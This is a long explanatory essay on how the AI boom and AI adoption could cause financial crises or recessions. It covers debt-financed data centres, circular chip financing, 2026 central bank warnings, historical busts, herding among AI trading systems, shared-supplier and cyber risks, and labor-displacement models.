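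A stock-market loss becomes a financial crisis when enough investors cannot repay their lenders and the lenders get into trouble too. In *Will the AI Bubble Trigger a Financial Crisis?* (2025), Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, described how this might happen. She disputed the common view that the AI boom would end like the dot-com boom. She accepted that many share-price bubbles since the Second World War had burst without causing a financial crisis, but pointed out that bubbles built on borrowed money are more dangerous and that one such bubble preceded the Great Depression.

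Her main example is a hedge fund that has borrowed heavily to buy technology shares. When prices fall, its lenders make margin calls, which are demands for more cash or collateral. The fund has to sell quickly at whatever price it can get. Its sales push prices down further and trigger margin calls at other funds. Funds that need cash will also sell assets unrelated to AI, which spreads the fall to other markets. If a fund still cannot raise enough, it defaults on its debts to brokers and banks.

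Banks that have lost money lend more cautiously. They may refuse to renew a loan to a bakery that has never used AI, and the bakery may close even though it was doing well. At this stage the trouble meets the definition of a financial crisis, because banks have stopped supplying credit normally.

Allen describes a second route through the loans that pay for data centres. Banks lend to private credit funds, investment funds that lend directly to companies, including the builders of data centres. If a builder defaults, the fund may be unable to repay its bank. A third route runs through stablecoins, digital tokens that people expect to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. If all the holders wanted their dollars back, the issuers would have to withdraw money from banks or sell US government bonds quickly. This route is more speculative because it requires people to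 lose confidence in AI and cryptocurrency at about the same time. Allen thinks they might, since the prices of the two have tended to move together and similar stories about new technology have supported both.

According to her figures, hedge funds owed a record $6.2 trillion in 2025, over 25% more than a year earlier, and banks had lent $1.7 trillion to other financial institutions, or 13% of all their loans. 樊 reported that in the Federal Reserve's figures a year later, hedge funds' leverage (the extent to which they use borrowed money) had reached its highest level since the data began in 2013, and that a small number of funds accounted for much of it.

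These totals overstate the danger from AI shares, because hedge funds also borrow to trade government bonds and interest-rate contracts. Banks had capital close to record levels, so they could absorb more losses before they had to cut lending. Allen herself said the financial system might well cope, particularly if the boom ended slowly. Her argument shows the need to check who has borrowed before inferring safety from the dot-com precedent.

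### How much debt there is and who holds it

For years, large technology companies paid for data centres mostly out of their own revenue. West (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee in June, described how the industry turned to debt once AI developers decided to build very large models. When a company borrows to invest and the investment fails, its lenders may lose money as well as its shareholders.

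The Federal Reserve first looked closely at this borrowing in its November 2026 report, and *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the main figures. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt that year to pay for advanced computing, about five times the total for 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of the bonds issued in 2026 by financially strong companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6% in 2023. More than $1.1 trillion of it was outstanding in public markets, not counting private loans, which are harder to measure.

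The figure in the headlines was larger. The Fed also counted over $3 trillion of commitments that seven big companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) do not record as debt. More than $1 trillion of this was for signed leases that had not yet started. The other $2 trillion or more was for guarantees and for take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer must pay even if it no longer wants the goods.

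The Fed warned that the $3 trillion is not directly comparable to the debt, so the two should not be added together. The $3 trillion is the most the companies could ever have to pay, with no discount for payments due many years from now. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, went through the seven companies' filings and found that most of it is their own leases and orders. Guarantees of other companies' obligations make up about 4%, or roughly $120 billion.

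Leases and orders that a company can't cancel affect who would bear the losses in a bust. Suppose a hyperscaler has agreed to rent a data centre for 15 years and finds after three that it doesn't need the space. The owner still receives rent and can repay its own lenders, so the hyperscaler's shareholders take the loss. The lease protects those lenders as long as the hyperscaler can pay, but it protects them less if it is short or lets the tenant end it early. Lenders who don't know the terms may not know how well they are protected.

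Investors other than banks hold most of the riskier parts of the debt. According to Lichtenberg, they include life insurers, private lenders and funds that buy high-yield bonds. In work described by Columbia Business School, the finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh adds pension funds, infrastructure investors and property trusts. He argues that this kind of finance moves risk around without reducing it. One of his examples is a data-centre project for Meta that investors funded with about $27 billion through a complicated structure. Some firms are considering leasing out AI chips and selling claims on the rent, as other firms do with aircraft.

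Banks are exposed to the projects less directly. The Fed found that the largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds, electricity companies and similar borrowers. Likely losses are smaller than this, since a loan to Microsoft or an electricity company would probably be repaid even after a bust. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't tell the good loans from the bad. Fed Governor Michael Barr said that this can make sell-offs worse, "as it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who can't tell which fund is in trouble may withdraw from all of them.

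The debt could also become much larger. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout*, which presents a paper by Van Nieuwerburgh, suggests that data centres could require investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, with an increasing share financed by debt. That is well above the 2.8% Goldman Sachs forecast for 2028, though the two figures may not cover quite the same spending. A bust in 2030 could therefore do much more damage to lenders than a bust in 2026.

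### Circular financing

Some of the money in the boom goes from suppliers to their customers and back again.

Suppose a supplier has made a batch of chips for $40 million and wants to sell it for $100 million. The customer is a new data-centre company with no money. The supplier buys $30 million of the customer's shares, and a lender lends the customer the other $70 million, with the chips as collateral. The supplier guarantees the lender at least $40 million for the chips if the customer defaults. The customer then pays the supplier $100 million. The supplier reports sales of $100 million and a profit of $60 million, although it provided $30 million of the sales money itself and no user has yet paid for any computing.

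If enough users come, the customer repays the loan and the supplier's shares in the customer rise in value. But suppose the customer repays only $20 million and then fails, still owing $50 million. The lender seizes the chips and sells them for only $15 million, because other failed data-centre companies are selling theirs too. The supplier has to pay $25 million under its guarantee.

The lender has recovered $60 million of its $70 million, a loss of $10 million before interest. The supplier has lost its $30 million of shares and the $25 million guarantee payment, which cuts its profit from $60 million to $5 million. It has also lost a customer it expected to buy more chips the following year.

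According to 樊, makers of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, often guarantee the chips' future value so that smaller companies can borrow to buy them, and often buy shares in those companies too. The Fed concluded that chip makers and hyperscalers could lose much more in a downturn than their balance-sheet debts would indicate. Nvidia's largest guarantee, for a data-centre campus in Ohio, could cost it up to $105 billion if a tenant became insolvent or stopped paying. However, Cape Fear Advisors notes that the guarantee takes effect only as leases begin and then shrinks over 20 years.

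Businesses such as car makers commonly lend to their customers. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, says that circular financing becomes a concern when demand funded by suppliers and investors outpaces what end users will pay for. It also says that many businesses and consumers do pay for AI services. But a supplier's sales figures include both the chips that users need and the chips that customers bought with the supplier's help, and the ECB warns in its review that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge.

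The short life of the equipment adds to the problem. The CFA Institute says that data-centre equipment may last only about five years and that new generations of chips quickly make old ones obsolete. A lender that holds three-year-old chips as collateral could find them worth very little even in a healthy market, and in a bust it would be selling them at the same time as everyone else.

### Whether the loop adds to the danger

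In autumn 2026, the Clark Center, the research centre that publishes Weldon's column, asked its panel of finance experts whether the economy depends too heavily on AI and whether circular financing makes this worse. Chicago Booth Review printed six of the answers. These were evenly split on both questions, excluding those that were undecided or enthusiastic.

Duffie agreed that circular financing adds to the risk, Parker disagreed, and Campbell Harvey of Duke University was uncertain. The example above gives some support to Parker's view that the losses stay inside the AI sector. The guarantee reduced the lender's loss from $35 million to $10 million by shifting $25 million to the supplier's shareholders, and the financial system copes better with losses to shareholders than with losses to lenders.

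The example also supports Duffie's view that the loop makes the system more fragile. The supplier lost its investment, its guarantee payment and its future sales at once and for the same reason. If it had given similar guarantees to 50 customers, it might have been unable to honour them all, and lenders who had relied on them would have lost their protection when they needed it.

Parker is right if lenders would have provided the $70 million without the supplier's guarantee, since it then only protected them. But if they lent because of the guarantee, it drew outside money into a project that would otherwise not have gone ahead. That possibility is hard to dismiss, because the Fed described strong companies using leases and guarantees to support borrowing by weaker ones. Bond funds and insurers hold much of the resulting debt, so much of the risk has already left the sector.

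Harvey was thinking of Lucent and Nortel, two makers of telecom equipment that lent to their customers before the crash of 2000. He thought Nvidia was crucially different because its lending is small compared with the cash it earns and its finances are much stronger than Lucent's were. Nvidia's results later in the autumn support this. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives Nvidia's net income for a single quarter as $65.3 billion, so even the full $105 billion for the Ohio campus is less than it would earn in two such quarters. Nvidia would earn less in a bust, but it could still lose a great deal before its own lenders had to worry.

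Cochrane disagreed that the bet on AI endangers the economy, comparing it to the bet on the internet in 1999, and worries more about shocks that hit many industries at once. Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania thought the bet does endanger the economy because hyperscalers dominate the share indices and have taken on more debt, and because suppliers fund their customers.

Cochrane's distinction is sound, but it's less clear which side AI belongs on. If an industry makes up a few per cent of the economy and its shares are scattered among many others, its troubles mostly don't spread. An industry that accounts for a third or more of the share index and nearly a third of new bonds from financially strong companies can cause the kind of general shock he has in mind. His examples include a financial crisis, which AI debt might cause.

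Steve Kaplan of Chicago Booth gave the most unusual answer, saying that the economy probably has a lot riding on AI but that the expected benefits are large enough to make the gamble "extremely favorable". One can therefore list the investment boom as an AI risk without thinking that anyone should stop investing.

### What central banks were warning about

By November 2026, central banks on both sides of the Atlantic had made the AI boom a main subject of their financial stability reports. They differed on how a bust would spread, mainly because their banks and investors are exposed to the boom in different ways.

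The ECB thought losses on AI-related assets would do little direct damage to euro area banks. It was more concerned about insurers, investment funds and other non-bank institutions, whose losses could spread to banks through their close links. Xinhua reported that European investors are also exposed through AI companies' borrowing in euros. An insurer that holds this debt could lose money on it without owning any technology shares.

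The ECB also saw signs of a boom nearing its end. It compared the period with the dot-com bubble and said that a wave of very large companies going public could be a sign of exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). Owners may be rushing to sell because they think the price won't get any better, but the companies may also need the money to build data centres, so the sign is not conclusive.

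According to its review, optimism about AI was supporting investment and share prices in 2026, while expensive energy and trade disputes were holding the economy back. The euro area grew by 0.4% in the third quarter. If the optimism disappeared, Europe would lose that support and still face expensive energy.

The Bank of England was concerned about AI borrowing. In late November it said that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one area more likely to spread, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank also thought share prices still looked high on some measures after the autumn's falls.

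US Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said on 16 November that the Fed's staff had started to model several AI scenarios, which Lichtenberg reported range from a growth boom to an AI disappointment. Regulators use such exercises to estimate how much banks could lose under given assumptions, not to predict those losses. The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* argues that looking only at share prices is too narrow, since the AI build-out may also change the financial system over the longer term.

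### The market falls of late 2026

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell by 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about how AI companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) also cites the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which investors thought might slow data centre construction.

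Chip makers did worse than the market as a whole. The PHLX index of their shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). After another drop on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). That was only slightly lower than a month earlier.

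There was little sign of trouble in the bond market before the worst of the falls. In the Fed's report, which used data up to 28 October, the extra interest investors charged companies, compared with the government, was still lower than usual. It had hardly changed since the spring for strong companies and had risen slightly for weaker ones, according to 樊. Business development companies, which are funds that lend to smaller firms and hold some of the riskier AI debt, were under more strain. Their prices had fallen, investors were taking out more money than they put in, and some funds were limiting withdrawals.

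Output had not visibly suffered. At the end of November, the macroeconomists in the survey that Econbrowser described still expected growth to continue, and the latest official figures had raised the estimate of third-quarter GDP. But that quarter ended in September, before share prices began to fall, and households and companies need time to change their plans. By early December, the United States had gone through the first steps of a possible bust, with lower expectations and lower share prices, but not the later steps.

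### Who held the debt in 2002 and 2008

Two earlier busts show how much difference it makes who has lent the money.

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet. Internet use grew quickly, but the companies had laid far more cable than anyone needed, competition drove prices down, and many of them failed. WorldCom, which had also falsified its accounts, went bankrupt in July 2002, then the largest bankruptcy in US history. The Nasdaq lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Yet the recession of 2001 lasted only eight months, and US output barely fell, although unemployment kept rising until the middle of 2003.

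Shareholders and bondholders took most of the telecom losses. They were poorer, but many had not borrowed to buy their investments, so they had no lenders to repay. Banks lost money too, but they had enough capital to keep lending.

In 2007 Americans owed about $1.3 trillion on subprime mortgages, the loans to riskier borrowers that set off the financial crisis. That is not much more in dollars than the public debt for advanced computing in October 2026, though the US economy was about half as large in 2007. The share-price losses of 2000 to 2002 were several times larger than the total subprime debt. But banks and investment firms held many of the securities based on these mortgages, and they had paid for them with short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew. When lenders refused, the firms had to sell assets or fail. US output fell by about 4%, and unemployment reached 10%.

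| | Telecom bust, 2000–2002 | Mortgage crisis, 2007–2009 | AI boom, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main borrowers | Telecom companies | Households | Hyperscalers, data-centre developers and smaller AI companies |
| Who held the debt | Mostly bondholders, with some banks and equipment makers | Banks, investment firms and funds, often with short-term borrowed money | Bond investors, insurers, pension funds and private lenders, with banks lending to some of them |
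| Collateral | Cable that lasted for decades | Houses | Buildings that last, and chips that may last about five years |
| Banks' position | Able to keep lending | Too little capital for their losses | Capital near record levels |
| Result | Mild recession | Financial crisis and deep recession | Lower share prices, with no recession by early December |

The AI boom looks more like the telecom boom on most of these points. The borrowers are companies, and the largest have strong cash flows that met most of their needs until 2026, as 樊 reported. American households have less debt relative to the size of the economy than usual, so they would be less exposed to a fall in share prices than they were to the fall in house prices.

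The AI investment boom differs from the telecom boom in two ways that could matter. The Fed expects the pace of investment to overtake that of the 1990s soon, so more money is at risk. And private credit funds, which were small in 2000, are now intermediaries between banks and many of the riskier borrowers. If those funds have mostly used their investors' money, those investors will probably bear the losses, as they largely did in 2002. But if the funds have borrowed a lot from banks, losses could spread to the banks, which would have to absorb them with their high levels of capital.

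## Downturns from AI systems at work

AI can harm the economy without an investment bust, either because it works very well or because it fails after many companies come to depend on it. In finance, similar trading systems might all sell at once, or a fault at one supplier might stop many banks from working. Companies might also replace workers with AI faster than those workers can find other jobs.

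People who study these dangers often treat the AI boom as a separate subject. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) was written for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. It focuses on how banks and investors use AI, and mentions the high share prices of AI companies only in a footnote, as an additional risk. It starts from five familiar weaknesses of finance, including heavy borrowing and dependence on a few suppliers, and examines how AI could make each one worse. It attributes the dangers to how companies and societies choose to use AI, not to the technology itself.

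### Why trading systems might sell together

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) expect AI to amplify the old causes of crises: too much borrowing, a rush for safety when trouble starts, and mistrust between firms that can't see each other's losses. They don't expect it to create new basic causes.

They describe a financial firm as trying to make as much profit as it can without going bankrupt. It focuses on profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day, survival matters more, and the firm sells whatever it can to get safe assets.

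Suppose ten funds each own $100 of the same bond and each has borrowed $89 to buy it. Every sale lowers the price by $2, so the first fund to sell gets $98, the second gets $96 and the tenth gets $80. Only the first five can repay their lenders. If nobody sells, all ten are safe. A fund that expects the others to hold should hold too, but a fund that expects them to sell should try to sell first.

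Human traders face the same choice, but they usually disagree about what is happening, and some will see a lower price as a bargain. If the funds all rely on similar models trained on similar data, they are more likely to reach the same conclusion at the same time, and then there may be nobody left to buy. Danielsson and Uthemann also worry about the companies that sell financial data and analysis, because only a few large ones remain, such as Bloomberg and S&P Global. Firms that buy from the same company will tend to notice and overlook the same dangers.

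Herding in finance is older than AI. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that financiers all learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and that four companies already supply more than half of the market for risk-management software. They think AI may make the herding worse.

Similar models could also calm a market. If they all treat a shock as minor, they will hold their assets or buy more, and prices will stop falling sooner than they would with nervous human traders. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to reduce everyday ups and downs but make rare extreme events worse. If they are right, regulators could learn very little from a few quiet years about how safe the system is.

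Much depends on whether the models can tell a minor shock from a serious one. They have few examples to learn from, because a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43, and every crisis is different. At the Atlanta Fed's panel *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (May 2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky described experiments in which he and his colleagues gave language models thinly disguised versions of seven financial upheavals, from the Great Depression to the interest-rate scares after 2022. The models tended to underreact to real crises and overreact to trivial events.

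These results don't fit well with the usual account, in which trading models all move to safe assets at once. A model that reacted too little to risk would keep its holdings while prices fell, and its owner might have to sell quickly later, when lenders demanded repayment. But a language model answering questions about a disguised crisis may behave quite differently from a system built to protect a portfolio.

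Kedrosky also described a simulation in which AI traders watched the whole market and adapted to one another. Once AI accounted for about 6% of the market, it began to move in step and had one crisis after another. He called the work purely experimental, and the threshold in such a simulation depends heavily on how the programmers let the traders behave. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor on the same panel, had let learning algorithms set prices for an asset. He and his colleagues could easily describe the algorithms' behavior but found it very hard to predict or explain. That makes it harder to test trading systems in advance.

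Most financial firms had not yet given AI this much freedom in 2026. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks were using generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, said in a speech on 30 September that most of these uses involved limited autonomy, though AI agents were beginning to gain more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026), the record of an industry discussion, similarly reports that firms used AI mostly for internal and administrative work and were gradually extending it to work with customers and markets. A crash caused by learning systems selling together was therefore mainly a danger for later years.

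### Less time to stop a run

Stopping a rush to withdraw money or sell assets takes time, because bankers have to find out who is in trouble and central banks have to decide whom to lend to. In the American panic of 1907, the banker J. P. Morgan persuaded other Wall Street banks to help contain the crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann fear that AI would leave no time for this. Selling that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours, and a bank's AI system might sell the bank's holdings before its managers could answer a call from the head of the Federal Reserve.

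Turning the system off might not help. Exchanges have long experience of pausing trading for a few minutes, but Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that a bank could safely switch off an AI system that much of its other work depends on.

The standard example of a very fast crash is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, found that a mutual fund company had used a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

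High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly began selling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund company's program sold even faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. Other buyers had mostly withdrawn, and the price fell more than 5% in under five minutes.

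The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their price began to recover, but the sell-off had already spread to the stock market, where shares in some large companies briefly sold for a penny. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day at its lowest. Most prices returned to near their earlier levels within about half an hour, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at the most abnormal prices.

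In 2015, after regulators had published their account of the 2010 flash crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. The orders made it look as though many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty the following year. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

The flash crash did not cause a recession because it had left the wider economy almost unchanged by the evening. The Dow closed about 3% lower, so pension savers had lost little and had no reason to spend less. Lenders could still sell the shares they held as collateral for roughly what they had been worth that morning. Cecchetti and colleagues say that prices have generally recovered quickly after flash crashes and only a few institutions have suffered. They worry that AI could speed up other parts of the financial system too, so that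 the next crash affects more than high-speed traders.

The crash of 19 October 1987 is a harder test because the Dow, which lost almost 23% in one day, took nearly two years to recover. Danielsson and Uthemann blame algorithmic trading for the crash. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling more as prices fell. Yet the next US recession did not begin until 1990. The Federal Reserve promised to supply whatever cash the system needed, and banks kept lending to brokers.

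So even a large and lasting fall that computers made worse did not cause a recession while lenders could still be repaid. AI-driven selling would be more dangerous if it hit funds that had borrowed heavily, and hedge funds' use of borrowed money was at a record high in late 2026. The two dangers could also combine if bad news about AI companies' profits started the selling and similar trading systems sped it up.

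The programs involved in the 1987 and 2010 crashes followed fairly simple rules and did not learn. Most AI safety researchers wouldn't call them AI. But Cecchetti and colleagues count plain algorithms as AI, so by their usage the world has already had AI-related crashes.

### Shared suppliers and stopped payments

Banks that never trade with each other may still depend on the same AI company. Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026), a special feature in the ECB's November review, found that financial firms could face shared risks even when they used AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). One bank might use a model to assess borrowers while another uses it to detect fraud. A flaw in the model could then harm both, though a regulator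 comparing their loans would see no connection between them.

The best-known failure of a shared supplier, which did not involve AI, came in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. Staff had to repair the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some banks had trouble serving customers, but most businesses were working again within days and no recession followed.

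An AI supplier could fail in other ways. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that a court might rule against the way a company trained its model, leaving customers without a service they rely on. A supplier might also run out of money, and an investment bust could cause several to do so at once. Even banks that had not lent to them would then have to quickly replace the AI products they use.

European banks have the added worry that most of their technology suppliers are abroad. Insurance Journal (2026) reported a warning from the Netherlands' top financial regulator that AI would expose European lenders to greater systemic threats because they rely on foreign technology companies. A banker in the same report said their firm was trying to map its connections to AI companies, which was complicated because it had to include the companies' electricity suppliers as well as its own loans to AI companies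 and data centres.

Cyberattacks could do more damage than accidents because an attacker can choose the worst target and moment. In its November review, the ECB listed rising cyber threats alongside "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". Another of its special features, Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), covers the relationship between AI and cybersecurity. Cecchetti and colleagues expect AI to help attackers build weapons that are more powerful, harder to detect and quicker to use. They say targets could include payment systems and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in many financial trades.

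Banks rely on incoming payments to make their own, so if one large bank can't send what it owes, the banks waiting for that money may be unable to pay others. In November 1985 a software fault left the Bank of New York unable to pass on the government bonds it was handling for other traders. It still had to pay for the bonds it received, but it couldn't collect payment for the ones it failed to deliver. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight, and the bank fixed the fault within about a day.

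Much of the output lost in a short stoppage is made up later, because people postpone most purchases instead of giving them up. The US economy produces roughly $80 billion of goods and services a day. If an attack stopped all business for three days and people later made up 80% of the lost output, the remaining loss would be about $50 billion, or less than 0.2% of a year's output. To cause a recession, an attack would probably have to last for weeks, destroy records of who owes what to whom, or frighten people into withdrawing their deposits. Cecchetti and colleagues note that a convincing fake video might be enough to start a bank run.

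Besides this kind of misuse, Cecchetti and colleagues include a possible loss of human control over AI among the features that could worsen four of the five weaknesses they identify. So finance experts and AI safety researchers already study some of the same events, though usually for different reasons.

### From layoffs to lower spending

In a displacement shock, people who lose their jobs to AI spend less, so other companies sell less and cut their own costs, often by laying off more workers. This can happen without an AI failure or an attack.

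Suppose US employers lay off a million office workers who each earned $80,000 a year, or $80 billion in total. AI does their work for $24 billion a year, saving the employers $56 billion. The workers get $24 billion a year from lower-paid jobs and benefits, so their income falls by $56 billion and they cut their spending by $50 billion.

New spending offsets part of this loss. The companies' owners spend perhaps a fifth of their extra profits, or $11 billion, and the AI suppliers spend $14 billion of their new revenue inside the country, on electricity, buildings and staff. Total spending still falls by $25 billion, and shops, restaurants and builders lose sales first. If half of their costs are wages and they cut wages in line with sales, they save $12.5 billion, which means 250,000 more layoffs among people who earn $50,000 each.

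These additional layoffs number only a quarter of the first million. If nothing else changes, each further round will be smaller than the one before and the process will die out. It could continue for much longer if weak sales led companies to automate faster to protect their profits.

On these numbers, a million layoffs would not cause a recession, since $25 billion is less than 0.1% of US output. Ten million layoffs would affect about 6% of American workers and initially reduce spending by about $250 billion, or 0.8% of output. That is still less than the investment bust in the earlier example. The economy would produce nearly as much as before because AI would be doing the work of the ten million people who lost their jobs. A severe displacement shock might therefore not count as a recession if judged mainly by output, although it would certainly be a macroeconomic shock.

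### What can stop the loop

Lower prices are one reason past automation has not left most people poor. In the example, employers kept the whole $56 billion. If competition forced them to pass it on through lower prices, their customers would have $56 billion more to spend on other things, which could replace most of what the displaced workers no longer spend. That spending would create jobs, though perhaps in different towns and for people with different skills.

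New kinds of work also appear, which economists call the reinstatement effect. In the long run, this has usually offset the loss of old jobs. The effect may be getting weaker, because some research suggests that new work has not always kept pace with displacement over the past four decades.

Owners can keep the loop from starting if they spend or invest their extra profits at home. A company that uses its savings to build a data centre pays electricians and construction workers. The savings support fewer domestic jobs if most of the money goes on imported chips, and none if the company holds the cash.

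Governments and central banks can replace much of the lost spending. Unemployment benefits start automatically when people lose their jobs, and parliaments can add to them. A central bank can cut interest rates, which makes it cheaper for families to buy houses and for companies to invest. Cutting rates should be easier in a displacement shock than in a recession caused by expensive energy, because AI that lowers costs should also hold down inflation. But rates can only fall so far, and cheap loans may do little for a 55-year-old accountant whose profession is shrinking.

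These remedies all take time, so the speed of the layoffs matters at least as much as their number. US employers hire roughly five million people in an ordinary month. They could probably absorb ten million displaced workers over a decade, but would find it very hard to do so in a year.

### The Citrini scenario

The most famous account of a displacement shock is fiction. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on 22 February 2026. The firm's founder, James Van Geelen, wrote it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. It is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028, and its introduction calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

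In the story, layoffs begin in early 2026 and at first raise profits. Share prices reach new records, and companies put the profits into more computing power. Output per hour grows faster than at any time since the 1950s. But wages stagnate, and white-collar workers who lose their jobs have to take worse-paid ones. Consumers then cut back, and the fictional pundits start talking about "Ghost GDP". By June 2028 unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak.

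Brady (2026) described the idea in a Fortune newsletter as AI that is "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". This combination is unusual because investors could be right about the technology and still lose their money.

Markets fell after the essay came out, and IBM's shares dropped 13% on the Monday. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip that a self-published work of fiction had helped to cause. The essay was probably only one of the causes, since software shares had been falling for weeks and new US tariffs took effect on the Tuesday. Investors who were already nervous may have sold because the essay described what they feared, or because they expected other readers to sell.

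Within days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight. Fortune (2026) reported that he used up-to-date economic data to argue against the scenario. Such data can show that mass displacement had not begun by February 2026. They are weaker evidence about 2028, because in the scenario the headline figures look excellent until consumers start to cut back.

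The Clark Center also asked its panel of finance experts about the essay's theme, specifically whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the share valuations of companies with many white-collar employees. Weighted by the experts' confidence, 61% of the answers were uncertain, 10% agreed and 29% disagreed, according to the Clark Center Forum.

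The panel answered a question about share prices that assumed a productivity boom, so the result doesn't show what its members thought of the whole scenario. A company that replaces half its accountants with AI might become more valuable, at least until its customers run short of money. An expert could therefore disagree with the statement and still fear mass unemployment, or agree with it without expecting a recession.

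Anil Kashyap, an economist at the Clark Center, objected more directly that the scenario "assumes large organizations respond way, way more quickly than is plausible", and he invited anyone who works in one to ask whether their employer could change that fast. If he is right, most of the remedies would have time to work. Some companies have moved quickly, though. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Block is a young technology firm run by a founder, so it may be a poor guide to how quickly an insurance company or a hospital could change. Chief executives also have reasons to credit AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

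### Why companies might not stop themselves

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why companies might not hold back from layoffs, even if those layoffs destroy the spending they depend on. In the model, several identical companies compete in one industry, and each chooses how much of its work to automate. They can all see exactly how layoffs will reduce their sales.

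The paper's illustrative figures can be applied to a job that pays $80,000. AI does the work for 30% of the wage, or $24,000, which saves the company $56,000. The worker recovers 30% of the lost income through another job or benefits and would have spent half of the remaining $56,000 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $28,000 in sales. If the industry has ten companies, the one that automates the job bears only a tenth of this loss, or $2,800, and its rivals bear the other $25,200.

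Now suppose that fitting AI into this job costs $40,000. The company still gains $13,200 by automating it. But the ten companies together lose $12,000, because they save $56,000 in total and lose $68,000 to installation costs and reduced sales. Each company has the same reason to automate regardless of what the others do, so they all automate and all end up with lower profits. An agreement not to automate would not last, since every member would gain by breaking it.

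Let *s* be the saving per automated job, *ℓ* the sales the industry loses per automated job, *N* the number of companies, and *k* a measure of how quickly jobs become harder to automate. Each company automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs, while the share that would maximise the companies' joint profits is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. These formulas hold when both shares lie between zero and one. The difference between the shares is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which is zero for a monopoly and grows with the number of competitors. With the paper's figures and a very large number of companies, each company automates twice the share that would maximise joint profits.

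Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that more productive AI widens the gap, because each company hopes to take customers from its rivals and none succeeds. Letting wages adjust delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Of the policies they compare, only a tax on automation fully corrects the incentive, though retraining helps narrow the gap.

The model is a good answer to the claim that sensible managers would see the danger and stop, but it is much weaker evidence that a recession would follow. In the basic version, the industry produces as much as before, and lower spending only pushes down its prices. The paper counts the losses to workers' incomes and owners' profits, but not what buyers gain from paying less. Companies also make their choice only once, so the model has no second round of layoffs. Owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, although the paper later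 relaxes this assumption.

Different assumptions about customers can reverse the effect of AI on jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a developing economy in which some people have formal jobs and others work informally, for example as street traders. In one version, households switch easily between what the two sectors sell. When the world price of AI falls, they move so much of their spending to formal companies that formal employment rises from the first quarter, even though AI replaces workers inside each company. This result depends on households' willingness to switch and may not apply to American office work, but it shows that employment doesn't necessarily fall in a model where AI replaces workers.

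### How AI could worsen an ordinary recession

Gita Gopinath's argument avoids many of these difficulties because it doesn't require AI to start the recession. In a speech the IMF published as *Crisis Amplifier?* (2024), she took it as certain that the world would have another downturn, whatever the cause, and asked how AI would affect it.

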